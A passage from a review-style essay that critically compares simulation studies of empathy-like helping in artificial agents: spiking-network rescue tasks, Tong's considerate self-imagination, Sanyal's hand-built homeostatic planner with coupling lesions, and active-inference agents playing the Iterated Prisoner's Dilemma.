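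The experimenters also tried the model on two Nao robots, which are small humanoids. One robot learned to link the forced bending of its own arm with a pain signal. Its only form of rescue was to call out "Stop it!" when someone bent the other robot's arm. The experimenters fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's network, so the first robot did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

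### Ten snowdrifts and three agents

In a second task, three agents share an 8 × 8 grid with ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, all three receive 6 points and that agent loses 4. Zhao and colleagues counted the drifts cleared per episode at five levels of empathy. They also limited how much of the grid each agent could see.

| Area each agent sees | 100% empathy | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
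|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 8.53 | 8.42 | 4.60 | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 × 5 squares | 8.22 | 7.89 | 6.00 | 2.12 | 0.31 |
| 3 × 3 squares | 6.79 | 5.99 | 4.91 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Highly empathic agents cleared most of the snow even with a restricted view. Agents at 50% empathy cleared more with either restricted view than with a full view. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents in the middle range base their choices on what their partners do, and that a restricted view gives them fewer chances to wait for someone else to clear the snow.

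However, the task is a weak test of altruism because an agent ends up 2 points better off by clearing a drift. A selfish agent would prefer that another agent do it, but still gains by clearing the drift itself if nobody else will. Three agents that leave nearly all the snow are therefore failing to serve even their own interests. The drifts also put every agent in a negative emotional state at the start, so clearing them may relieve an agent's own distress as well as its partners'. Inhibiting the emotion neurons would weaken both motives.

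Zhao and colleagues compared their model, which cleared about 8.5 drifts, with four other methods. DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning agent, cleared 4.28. Empathic DQN, which Bussmann and colleagues tried on the robot and the cat, cleared 4.59. An agent averse to inequality cleared 6.2, and agents that shared their rewards cleared 6.71.

Since coupling is equivalent to a weighted shared reward, something else must explain the lead over the reward-sharing agents, such as a larger weight or the different learning rule. The learning rule clearly matters, because ordinary DQN cleared about four more drifts than the spiking agents at 0%, though neither has empathy. That gap is nearly as large as the one between DQN and the full model.

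Zhao and colleagues describe empathic DQN as cognitive empathy and contrast its low score with those of methods that act directly on the reward. Empathic DQN is itself a form of coupling, so this comparison does not replace the missing observation-only control, which would test the effect of information alone.

### Imagining the effect on someone else

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong (2024) replaced the distress signal with an estimate of how an action changes another's prospects. The task comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent on a small grid has to reach a goal, free anyone trapped in a vat and leave empty vats intact.

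The agent learns several value functions Qᵢ alongside its main task. Each one estimates how much reward the agent could collect from a given state if the rewards were assigned at random. Because the rewards are random, a high average value means roughly that many possibilities are open from that state. Someone stuck in a vat has few, and smashing the vat restores them. The empathy term averages this change over the N value functions:

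R_emp = (1/N) Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)]

Here s_other is the other person's state, a is the agent's action and ∅ means doing nothing. A similar term, R_nse, penalises actions that reduce the agent's own future possibilities, as breaking a vat can. The full reward is

R_total = (R_env − α · R_nse + β · R_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

where R_env is the ordinary reward from the task, and α and β are fixed weights. The imagined effect on the other person therefore enters as an addition to the reward, with β as its coupling weight. Tong presents the method as imagining consequences before acting. In the algorithm, the policy network chooses an action first. The agent then computes R_emp for that action and stores it as part of the reward on which the network trains. Imagination affects later choices through learning and does not veto an action at the moment of decision.

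Tong also trained agents with parts of the reward removed. With R_env and R_nse but no R_emp, the agent left most vats whole and hardly ever rescued anyone, even though its inputs still included the position of every other person. Among the group's rescue studies, this is the closest to an observation-only control, and the result agrees with the food-sharing test. The comparison is not clean, though, because the penalty for breaking vats gave the agent an active reason to avoid rescues.

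When someone was trapped, the agent did almost as well with only R_env and R_emp as with the full reward. When nobody was present, the R_nse penalty protected the vats. The agent's behaviour changed little when Tong varied α and β between 1 and 20, except that at 1 it sometimes smashed an empty vat to reach its goal sooner. The main version uses an ordinary neural network, and a spiking version also performed well.

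Random rewards partly address a problem with using oneself as a model of others. Bussmann and colleagues' agent assumes that others value what it values, whereas Tong's agent assumes only that others benefit from having more options. This second assumption holds more often, but it can still fail. For example, the agent would presumably also smash a vat in which someone was hiding from danger.

### How far the two sets of experiments can be compared

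| | Partner's state | Observation-only control | Cost of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-sharing test | Homeostatic (energy) | Yes | A meal |
| Feng and colleagues | Pain signal | No | Steps, with no competing task |
| Zhao and colleagues, rescue task | Distress signal | No | 1 point per extra step |
| Tong | Estimated future possibilities | Partial, with a penalty for smashing vats | Extra steps and the vat penalty |

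The rescue studies extend Yoshida and Man's finding that agents learn to help when their reward includes a partner's relief. Agents with different networks, learning rules and tasks also learned to help under such a reward, and Zhao and colleagues showed that helping increases with the size of that reward. The studies provide much less evidence for Yoshida and Man's other claim, that observing a partner's need is not enough to produce helping, because only Tong's control tests it directly, and that control is incomplete.

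The partner's need is also simpler in the rescue tasks. A rescue ends the distress at once, so the helper never has to judge how much help to give and cannot give too much in a single rescue, as a Possessor can in the grid. A neglected partner does not get steadily worse and die, so the distress signal is the only consequence of delay. The helper gives up points or time and is not regulating an internal need of its own while it decides, whereas the Possessor gives up food that it may need to stay alive. The rescue studies therefore cannot show how an agent's own hunger would affect its willingness to help.

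A small change to Zhao and colleagues' model could supply the missing control. Their formulas separate the input that reveals the partner's distress from the dopamine term in the reward. An experimenter could leave the emotion neurons at full strength, so that the policy still received the input, and set the factor of 30 to zero. By the same reasoning as in the food-sharing test, the agent should then walk straight to its own goal, since it would lose a point for every extra step and gain nothing from the rescue.

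## Removing and varying the coupling in a hand-built agent, 2026

In the food-sharing and rescue simulations, most agents learned to help over many trials, and a trained network's choices are hard to trace to their causes. In April 2026 Sanyal, an independent engineer, repeated the comparison between observation and coupling with an agent that does not learn. It simulates possible sequences of actions, scores each one and carries out the best. Sanyal set every formula and weight in the score by hand, so he could cut the coupling in a finished agent without changing anything else.

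He aimed to reproduce Yoshida and Man's result in a system small enough to take apart, and he does not present the work as a new discovery about helping.

### How the agent scores an action

The agent extends one that Sanyal built in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) to study proposed markers of machine consciousness. Sanyal does not claim that either agent is conscious. The earlier agent has a feedback loop that makes a sensation outlast its cause. It also computes valence, a number for how good its internal state is, and arousal, a number for how disturbed that state is. The new version adds a store of energy and a link to a Partner.

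The calculation starts with the agent's true energy E, which always stays between 0 and 1:

E_{t+1} = E_t − basal cost − movement cost − hazard cost + energy from food

The agent does not use E directly to work out its distress. It uses an internal estimate, M, and its distress is the amount by which M falls short of the setpoint s. The Partner's distress is the shortfall in P, the agent's figure for the Partner's energy. Coupled distress adds the two, with the coupling weight w on the Partner's (Sanyal writes it λ):

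d_self = max(0, s − M)

d_other = max(0, s − P)

d = d_self + w · d_other

Distress plays the same role as drive in Yoshida and Man's simulations, but it is calculated differently. Energy above the setpoint causes no distress. Distress is also not squared, so a meal relieves a nearly starved Partner no more than a mildly hungry one.

Coupled distress then lowers the energy that the agent predicts for itself, and the agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error PE:

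E_pred = M − k_h · d

PE = E_{t+1} − E_pred

M_{t+1} = M + k_pe · PE

Here k_h and k_pe are fixed positive constants, and the program keeps E_pred and M between 0 and 1. Oddly, these equations imply that an agent with a starving Partner tends to overestimate its own energy, a consequence Sanyal does not discuss. The more distressed the Partner is, the lower the prediction, so the agent's true energy exceeds the prediction by more and the correction pushes M upward.

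Sanyal next computes valence V and arousal A from coupled distress and prediction error, but describes them only in words. In the earlier agent, valence is higher when the internal state is closer to its setpoint, and arousal rises with the size of the prediction error and the demands on the body. Both feed back into the loop that sustains sensations and outputs a salience signal N.

The score of an action sequence sums four quantities over the simulated steps:

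J = Σ (2.0V − 1.2A − 0.8N − 0.4B)

B is called body-budget error. The score has no bonus for helping, novelty or progress towards a goal. The Partner's death does not end the episode, which removes one selfish reason for keeping it alive.

### One meal and one decision

In the first task, the Possessor has one item of food and a single step to EAT it, PASS it or STAY. The Possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20. If the Possessor eats, it ends at 0.79 and the Partner at 0.19. If it passes, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. The food therefore provides 0.25 energy to whoever gets it, and the Possessor gains no energy by giving it away.

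Because there is only one step, Sanyal could compute the better action exactly at any coupling weight. From this starting state, the choice switches from EAT to PASS at a weight of about 0.91. In the food-sharing test, the switch comes at 0.1 by one-step arithmetic. Sanyal also printed how much each term contributes to the difference between the two actions. A positive entry favours PASS.

| Coupling weight | Valence | Arousal | Salience | Body-budget error | Total | Choice |
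|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | +0.150 | 0.000 | −0.050 | −0.400 | EAT |
| 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | 0.000 | −0.031 | +0.077 | PASS |
| Change | +0.400 | +0.058 | 0.000 | +0.019 | +0.477 | |

Valence accounts for 84% of the change, arousal for 12% and body-budget error for 4%. At 0.95, valence and body-budget error still favour eating. Only arousal favours passing, as it did without any coupling. The coupling works mostly by reducing the advantage of eating.

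This is surprising if the agent passed food to relieve the coupled distress. The corridor results below imply a setpoint of 0.7. With that setpoint, and measured by true energy, passing reduces the Partner's distress by 0.25, which counts as about 0.24 at this weight, while eating reduces the Possessor's by only 0.16. Passing should therefore leave coupled distress lower, but the negative entry for body-budget error means that passing leaves it higher.

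The simplest explanation is that the one-step score uses the Partner's distress from before the meal, which is 0.5 whichever action the Possessor takes. This reproduces every entry in the table to three decimals, and puts the switch at a weight of 0.913, if valence is 1 − 2d with a floor at zero, arousal is the size of the prediction error plus d, k_h is 0.25 and k_pe is 0.5. Sanyal does not state these assumptions, which are a reconstruction from the published figures. His public code would show whether they are right.

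The Possessor may pass the food for a reason other than the Partner's benefit. The Partner's distress keeps valence close to its floor whatever the Possessor does, so eating would raise valence by only 0.05 at a coupling weight of 0.95, compared with 0.25 without coupling. Eating also produces a larger prediction error and so more arousal, which outweighs this small gain.

Under this reconstruction, STAY and PASS should score equally because both leave the Possessor with the same energy, so some unstated detail must favour PASS. An easy way to check the reconstruction would be to add an action that throws the food away. If the reconstruction is correct, that action would score as well as PASS, and the one-step task would be poor evidence of helping.

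### A delivery along the corridor

The second task requires planning. The Possessor starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the Partner at the right end and a hazard in the centre. It can move LEFT or RIGHT, GET food, EAT, PASS or STAY. An episode lasts 18 steps, and the planning horizon is 10 steps.

Without coupling, the Possessor fetches food, eats it and then idles. With coupling, it carries the food across the corridor and passes it at step 9.

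| | Uncoupled | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor's final energy | 0.745 | 0.605 |
| Partner's final energy | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Average of the lower energy, as a share of the setpoint | 0.15 | 0.3286 |

The helper finishes 0.14 lower than it would have otherwise, and the Partner finishes 0.25 higher. There is little doubt in this task, unlike the one-step task, that the agent is responding to the Partner, because the delivery takes a long sequence of moves that would otherwise be pointless. Even if the score registers the Partner's relief one step late, a ten-step plan can still include it.

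Sanyal reports that the coupled agent rescued the Partner in every run. He counts a rescue whenever a transfer raises the Partner's energy above its initial level, even if the Partner does not recover to its setpoint. Both of the Partner's final energies are consistent with a start at 0.20, a loss of 0.01 per step and a gain of 0.25 from a meal. Adding a setpoint of 0.7 reproduces both published averages exactly. With these values, the Partner's energy peaks at 0.35, half its setpoint, just after the meal and then declines again.

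Under this definition, any delivery in the episode would count as a rescue, because the Partner loses at most 0.18 over 18 steps and a meal restores 0.25. The rescue rate therefore gives no information beyond the rate of helping in this task.

### Four conditions and two behaviours

Sanyal ran all four conditions in both tasks. The observation-only agent and the agent with neither observation nor coupling behaved identically and never helped. The coupling-only and full agents also behaved identically to each other, but always helped.

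The second match differs from Yoshida and Man's result, in which the coupling-only Possessor gave food less selectively than the full one. Sanyal's coupling-only agent has no separate channel for observing the Partner's energy, but the coupling already gives it a value for that energy, which it needs to compute its own distress while planning. His design therefore cannot show what observation adds to coupling.

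The first match was certain in advance, a limit Sanyal acknowledges, because the Partner's energy cannot affect the score when the coupling weight is zero. The observation-only agent receives the Partner's energy level, but no formula that affects its choice uses it. He concludes that access to another's state has no effect in this controller, but that richer systems might still help from observation alone.

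Yoshida and Man's observation-only network received the Partner's energy as an input to its policy, although it had no use for that information in their environment. Sanyal's agent has no connection through which it could use such information. His null result therefore confirms that he built the control as described, but adds no evidence about observation in general.

Sanyal had met the same problem in an earlier agent that had no partner. A lasting internal signal had little effect on the agent's behaviour until he connected it to the choice of action. He exposed three versions to a hazard for one step and then removed it. In two of them, the feedback loop kept the sensation going afterwards. The version whose valence and arousal entered the score kept planning cautious moves for about 90 steps, compared with 5 for the other two.

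### Cutting and scrambling the coupling

The main advantage of a hand-built agent is that an experimenter can change one part at a time. Sanyal made three interventions on the coupled agents, which he calls lesions, after the damage that neuroscientists study to learn what a part of the brain does.

- The sham lesion leaves the coupling intact, as a control for the procedure itself.
- "Coupling off" stops the Partner's distress from entering the agent's own.
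- "Shuffled partner" keeps the coupling but gives it an incorrect value for the Partner's energy.

Helping persisted after the sham lesion in both tasks and disappeared after the other two lesions. In the corridor, those two lesions reduced the Partner's final energy from 0.27 to 0.02, the same as with an uncoupled Possessor. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the loss of helping must come from the change to the coupling.

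For "coupling off", this conclusion follows almost automatically, because the intervention turns a coupled agent into an uncoupled one. The published score breakdown for the lesioned agent matches the uncoupled agent's in every entry. The agent is a planner, so it recalculates from its current formulas and has no habits. A trained network might have kept helping out of habit after the experimenter removed the reward that taught it to help.

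Sanyal had discussed this kind of circularity in the earlier paper, where he cut the feedback loop and found that sensations no longer lasted. He accepted that the result was partly true by construction and treated it mainly as a check that the program worked as intended. It makes sense to read the results of the social version the same way.

The shuffled signal is the more informative test because it leaves the coupling active. It rules out that any extra source of distress would make the agent give food away. The result also fits the explanation that some coupled Possessors helped with an untrained decoder because its distorted estimates still followed the Partner's energy. Sanyal tested only a correct signal and an incorrect one, so it is unknown how distorted the signal can be before the agent stops helping.

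### Sixty-four seeds and one observation

Sanyal ran each condition with 64 seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and researchers usually repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much the result depends on chance. Yoshida and Man's 20 training runs per condition serve this purpose, since each network starts from different random weights and collects different experience.

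Nothing in Sanyal's validated tasks is random. The starting energies, layout and planner's calculations are the same each time, so all 64 runs produced the same trajectory. A helping rate of 100% means that the agent helped once and the computer repeated the calculation 63 times. Each condition has only one independent observation, so a confidence interval would not make sense.

Sanyal describes the reruns as a check for hidden randomness and his results as exact outcomes, not statistical estimates. The results are certain within the model, but they apply to only one starting state in each task. Testing 64 different starting states would have been much more informative than running 64 seeds. A map of the better action over a range of energies, like the four-row table for the food-sharing test, would have shown whether the coupled agent gives food only to a needy Partner.

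### Varying the weight and the cost of living

In the corridor, Sanyal tested coupling weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, each under a low, medium and high metabolic load. Changing the load simultaneously changes basal energy use, the energy used to move and the energy gained from food.

Under low load, the agent helped at every weight from 0.25 upward. Stronger coupling did not steadily improve the pair's outcome, and the burden on the helper rose sharply at a weight of 1.0. Under medium and high load, the agent did not help at any weight.

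Under low load, helping must begin at a coupling between 0 and 0.25, far below 0.91, though Sanyal did not sample any values in that range. He attributes the gap to the different layout, planning horizon and metabolic costs. The longer horizon probably matters a good deal, since a plan of several steps can count the benefit of a delivery more than once, while the one-step score may not count it at all.

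He interprets the failures under heavier load as a limit on what coupling can achieve when energy is scarce and time is short. The published averages suggest a more specific cause, that the Partner ran out of energy before a delivery could reach it. The lower of the two energies averaged 0.038 of the setpoint under medium load and 0.024 under high load. If the Partner again started at 0.20 with a setpoint of 0.7, these averages mean that its energy ran out at about the sixth step under medium load and the fourth under high load. Under low load, the delivery did not happen until step 9.

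So the Partner had probably run out of energy before any food could reach it. In that case the coupling weight made no difference, and even an agent that gave all its weight to the Partner's state would have failed. The ten combinations of weight with medium or high load then don't show how strong a coupling an agent needs when it uses more energy to stay alive. To find out, Sanyal would have to place the food closer or give the Partner more energy at the start, then raise the Possessor's own energy use until it stopped helping.

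### Whether the coupling is a welfare term in disguise

Adding two agents' drives together, as Yoshida and Man did, is mathematically the same as giving the helper a weighted share of its partner's reward. Sanyal argues that his coupling is different and "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". The alternative he has in mind is a score of the form

J_welfare = J_self + β · U_partner

where U_partner measures how well the Partner is doing and β is a fixed weight. With a score like this, the planner would rate the Partner's outcome separately and add it to the agent's own.

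In his agent, the Partner's distress enters earlier, by changing the energy that the agent predicts for itself. The prediction error then changes the agent's estimate of its own energy at the next step. The agent computes valence, arousal and salience from this estimate with the ordinary formulas for self-regulation. The planner ranks sequences of actions only by the agent's own resulting internal state, which on this account now includes the Partner's need.

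The published numbers give this argument some support that Sanyal does not mention. If coupling added a fixed bonus for the Partner's welfare, scaled by the weight, the advantage of passing would rise in a straight line as the weight increased. A line from −0.400 at a weight of zero to +0.077 at 0.95 crosses zero at about 0.80. The actual switch is at 0.91, so the advantage must rise slowly at first and steeply near the end, as it would if the valence had a floor.

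However, one of the four scored terms fits the welfare formula exactly. Sanyal's table of symbols defines body-budget error as coupled distress. Written out, its contribution to the score is

−0.4B = −0.4 · d_self − 0.4w · d_other

The second part is a penalty on the Partner's distress, added directly to the score. It has the form β · U_partner, where U_partner = −d_other and β = 0.4w, or 0.38 at the tested weight. In the earlier agent, the corresponding term was the agent's distance from its own setpoint. Sanyal kept the weight of −0.4 but changed what the term measures, so his statement that the score has no term of this form is wrong as it stands.

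We can estimate how much this matters from the breakdown. If body-budget error covered only the Possessor's own shortfall and contributed −0.050 at a weight of 0.95, as it does without coupling, the total would be +0.058 instead of +0.077, and the agent would still pass the food. Sanyal could therefore remove the explicit penalty without losing his result in the one-step task. Nobody has published the same breakdown for the corridor.

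Removing it would not settle the matter, because valence and arousal also depend on coupled distress. Whatever their formulas, the planner still ranks actions by a quantity that depends on both agents' energy. One can always write such a quantity as a joint objective for two agents. It would be more complicated than a weighted sum, but the designer would still have put the Partner into it and chosen the weight.

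The lesions cannot show that coupling is more than a reward bonus, though Sanyal also cites them as evidence that it is. If he had built an agent with the score J_welfare and then deleted the welfare term, helping would have stopped in the same way, with the planner and the actions unchanged. Giving that term a false value for the Partner's energy could also have stopped helping.

A better test would put the Partner in distress where the agent cannot help. An added welfare term would then lower the score of every action by the same amount and leave the agent's choices unchanged. Coupling through the agent's internal state could still change those choices, because a distressed Partner alters the agent's estimate of its own energy and how much its valence can rise. If a coupled agent ate less or took fewer risks near the hazard while its Partner was starving out of reach, no added welfare term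 could have produced that behaviour.

The reconstruction of the one-step task predicts an effect of this kind, since the Partner's distress makes the Possessor's own meal less attractive even though the score leaves out the relief that passing would bring. Such an effect would confirm Sanyal's claim that his mechanism differs from a welfare bonus. It would also make the mechanism a less reliable source of help than a welfare bonus, which favours whatever improves the Partner's condition. Distress that only makes the helper's own meal less attractive gives it no reason to prefer feeding the Partner over doing nothing.

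### Replication so far

Sanyal calls his study a "minimal mechanistic replication-and-decomposition" of the difference between observation and coupling. He works independently of Yoshida and Man, and his study reproduces the pattern they reported. But he trained no networks and used neither their tasks nor their code, so his results do not show whether their learned agents would behave the same way if someone else trained them. Their survival times with trained and untrained decoders still come from a single set of runs.

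A search of preprints released since June 2025 found no independent repetition of either study. The search was narrow and could have missed a repetition under another name. *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), a tentative schedule for the artificial life conference, lists Sanyal's study as a full paper on 17 August, in a session on artificial life as experimental philosophy.

Sanyal's runs should be easy to repeat, because the public code for *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* includes automated tests and the commands for both social tasks, the lesions and the sweep. The system is deterministic, so anyone who runs these commands should get his numbers exactly, but this would only confirm that the program does what he reported. An independent rewrite of the agent from the published equations would be a stronger check. The paper alone isn't enough for this, because it omits the formulas for valence and arousal, the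 two terms that account for nearly all of the switch from eating to passing.

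## Predicting a partner versus valuing its outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2026

In Sanyal's simulation and in the food-sharing test, the Partner can only wait for food. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026) studied partners that make their own choices. They posted the paper in February and corrected several of its results in an August revision. Their agents have no energy to regulate and instead play the Prisoner's Dilemma for points. The experimenters control separately whether an agent learns to predict its opponent and how much it values the opponent's points.

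### Payoffs and the score

The game is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Weis and colleagues also used. In each round, both players choose before either sees the other's move. Albarracin and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, opponent 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, opponent 0 | 1 point each |

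The agents choose by active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. G depends on how well the likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much the agent expects to learn. In this game the first part is the negative of the expected payoff, so a higher expected payoff lowers G. The second part slightly favours moves that should reveal what kind of opponent the agent faces.

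Each agent scores a move by

G_social = (1 − λ) · G_self + λ · G_other

where G_other is computed from the opponent's payoff, and λ runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Unlike Sanyal's λ, which is the coupling weight itself, this λ also reduces the weight on the agent's own points as it rises. It works like the α that Peysakhovich and Lerer put on a partner's reward, so it converts to the coupling weight in the food-sharing studies by

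w = λ / (1 − λ)

Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 therefore corresponds to λ = 1/3.

In *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents*, Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the idea on autonomous mobile robots that had to behave appropriately around others in a range of situations. According to Albarracin and colleagues, a robot using this method reuses its own model to simulate another's perspective and can choose movements that lower the other's expected free energy. The method was meant to improve coordination and keep safer distances between robots. The robots did not play a repeated game in which one could profit by exploiting another.

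### Cooperation in a single round

Whether cooperation is the better move depends on what the agent expects its opponent to do. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns the agent 2 points fewer than defecting and the opponent 3 more. Cooperating is then better if 3w exceeds 2, so w must be above 0.67 and λ above 0.4. If the opponent defects, the agent gives up only 1 point by cooperating and the opponent gains 4, so w need only exceed 0.25 and λ 0.2.

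If the agent thinks its opponent will cooperate with probability q, the advantage of cooperating, in weighted points, is

5λ − 1 − q

The more confident an agent is that its opponent will cooperate, the less reason it has to cooperate itself. Under the game's payoffs, an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, and its cooperation helps a cooperator less than it would help a defector.

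| λ | Equivalent w | Better move if the opponent will defect | Better move if the opponent will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Defect | Defect |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Either | Defect |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | Cooperate | Either |
| 0.5 | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

When the weight is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent does best by doing the opposite of its opponent. The weight that produced reliable helping in the food-sharing test falls in this range. Two agents with that weight, each predicting the other correctly and looking only one round ahead, would not settle into mutual cooperation, because each would do better by defecting whenever it expected the other to cooperate. This incentive to defect does not arise with a helpless Partner. These thresholds apply only to these payoffs.

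### The crossover in repeated play

The agents choose with some randomness. Leaving aside the value of information, an agent that looks one round ahead cooperates with probability

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5λ − 1 − q)))

where β sets how closely it follows the score. Such an agent ignores future rounds, so a long game affects its choices only by changing q.

When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose steeply at a λ of about 0.40 to 0.45 (a w of about 0.67 to 0.82). Albarracin and colleagues calculated the steepest point as 0.451. Single-round arithmetic gives a similar value. With β at 4, the value they used to check the calculation, an agent that expects cooperation will cooperate two thirds of the time at λ = 0.435, which is roughly where the rate of mutual cooperation climbs fastest. The crossover is therefore the single-round threshold of 0.4, raised slightly by the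 randomness in the agents' choices.

The crossover was about 0.24 in the February version. The same formula gives 0.235 if the agents expect their opponents to defect, so the two versions seem to differ in what the agents predicted rather than in how much they cared. The revision still seems to show this difference in one place. When one agent has a λ of 0.2 and its partner has a λ of 0.7, they both cooperate in 49.1% of rounds in one chart and 1.8% in another. The formula gives 50% if the first agent expects defection and 1.8% if it expects cooperation. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and the public code should show whether it is right. If it is, the crossover cannot be read as a fixed amount of concern that cooperation requires, even within this game.

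Albarracin and colleagues conclude that the steep rise is not a real phase transition, such as water freezing, though they compare it to one. In games of 200, 350 and 500 rounds, a statistical sign of the transition, which would have persisted in a real one, weakened as the games got longer.

### Prediction with no weight on the partner

The closest comparison to the observation-only condition uses agents that learn to predict their opponents but have λ set to 0. Each agent keeps a large set of guesses about its opponent, each made up of four numbers: how inclined the opponent is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to past moves, how consistent its choices are, and how much it values the other player's points. After every round, the agent gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the opponent's move. While the guesses still disagree, the agent relies partly on a simpler prediction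 based on the payoffs.

Albarracin and colleagues paired two agents of this kind, each planning one step ahead. With λ at 0, the pair stayed in mutual defection, with effectively no mutual cooperation. With a positive λ and the same prediction system, the pair settled into mutual cooperation.

One could have predicted the selfish result from the rules, as with the observation-only Possessor. At λ = 0, the advantage of cooperating is −1 − q, which lies between −1 and −2 whatever the agent predicts. With β = 4, two such agents that expected defection would each cooperate by accident in about 1.8% of rounds, and both would do so in about 3 rounds in 10,000. Better prediction could not change this while the agents looked only one step ahead.

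The control is still better than Sanyal's, in which the Partner's energy could not affect the choice of action. Here the prediction does affect it. An agent with λ at 0.3 should cooperate if it predicts that its opponent will probably defect, and defect if the opponent will probably cooperate. The selfish agent uses the same prediction only to calculate how much it will gain by defecting.

Learning about the opponent had a small effect on agents with some concern for it. In the revision, learning modestly increased cooperation with a cooperative partner near the crossover, but had much less effect than λ. In the February version, learning instead lowered mutual cooperation at λ = 0.2, from 45.0% to 43.2%. Because the direction of the effect changed between versions, neither result is strong evidence.

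The increase also may not mean that discovering a trustworthy partner encourages cooperation. If the agents planned one step ahead, then under the formula, learning could increase cooperation only by making an agent *less* sure that its partner would cooperate. Alternatively, the agents may have cooperated to find out more about their partners. Albarracin and colleagues say that isolating the effect of this information-seeking would take a dedicated experiment.

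### Planning ahead against tit-for-tat

A selfish player can have a reason to cooperate if cooperating now makes its opponent cooperate later. An agent that plans only one step ahead cannot take this into account, so Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents that compare whole sequences of moves.

When two planners with equal λ played each other, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation just below the crossover. Albarracin and colleagues attribute this to weak reciprocity, since cooperating in one round did little to make the partner cooperate in the next. The drop was larger in a simpler test in which the agents did not learn about their opponents. At λ = 0.3, mutual cooperation fell from 78% of rounds with one step of planning to 56% with four.

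The simpler test may be weaker evidence about foresight than it seems. The planner averages its score over the steps it looks ahead while β stays the same, so looking further ahead shrinks the difference the first move makes and the choice becomes more random. That would lower cooperation where it started high and raise it where it started low, and the published numbers follow this pattern. With payoffs that made defecting less tempting, cooperation at λ = 0.3 rose from 17% to 20%. In the February results, it stayed at about 26% at λ = 0.2, where each agent was already choosing almost at random.

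The effect was reversed against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Planning further ahead greatly increased both the agent's cooperation and its payoff over 60 rounds, repeated with 10 random seeds. Cooperation brings a return here because tit-for-tat responds by cooperating in the next round.

The agent in that test had λ set to 0.3, so it gave its opponent's points 43% of the weight of its own. In a single round against a cooperator, defecting earned it only 0.5 weighted points more than cooperating, compared with 2 points for a selfish agent. The result shows that foresight can lead to cooperation in an agent that gives some weight to its partner's points, but leaves open whether it would do so in a selfish agent (λ = 0).

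Some arithmetic suggests that it could. Suppose a selfish agent knows that it faces tit-for-tat, has just cooperated and plans two rounds ahead.

| Planned moves | Points over two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Defect, then defect | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The best plan starts with cooperation and ends with betrayal. But the agent makes a new plan each round, and that plan also starts with cooperation, so the agent never reaches the betrayal. It should therefore cooperate throughout, apart from random lapses, even though it has no concern for its opponent.

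To cooperate out of self-interest, an agent needs a good prediction of how its opponent will respond. If a selfish agent expects its opponent to cooperate in the current round, cooperating is better only if it raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by more than 50 percentage points. Tit-for-tat easily meets this condition, but the planner might not predict that, because it uses the simpler prediction for every step after the first. Repeating the test at λ = 0 would show whether the agent's predictions are good enough.

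Agents that value only their own payoffs have learned to cooperate in other versions of this game. The learners that Weis and colleagues trained did so, as did the active inference agents in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023). The active inference agents had no λ and no separate model of the opponent. Each learned the probability of each of the four joint outcomes, given the previous outcome and its own next move. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator received 1.

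Two identical agents first defected, then alternated between defecting and cooperating, and finally cooperated for good. Because they started alike and chose without randomness, they always made the same move, so neither saw one player defect while the other cooperated. Each therefore learned that defecting leads to mutual defection and cooperating to mutual cooperation, as if its choice controlled the other's.

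The cooperation depended heavily on this symmetry. When one agent learned faster, it tried cooperating first, met defection and went back to defecting, while the slower agent learned that defecting was rewarded. Many such pairs never left mutual defection, though some randomness in the agents' choices let more of them escape. Demekas and colleagues thus show that agents can cooperate without concern for each other, but even a small difference between them can disrupt this cooperation.

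### Unequal concern

An agent that values its opponent's points is easy to exploit if the opponent does not return the concern. In the revised experiments, an agent with λ at 0.6 earned about 4.9 points per round less than a selfish opponent, out of a possible gap of 5. Albarracin and colleagues also matched this agent with an opponent that defected every time, for 100 rounds with 10 seeds. The agent averaged 0.00 points per round and its opponent 5.00, even though the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly. Cooperating still gave it more weighted points, because with λ at 0.6, giving a defector 5 points is worth 3 and mutual defection is worth only 1. Against tit-for-tat, the same agent and its opponent averaged 2.98 points each. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent lower its λ when it infers that its partner has little concern for it, but they have not built this.

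### From points to bodily needs

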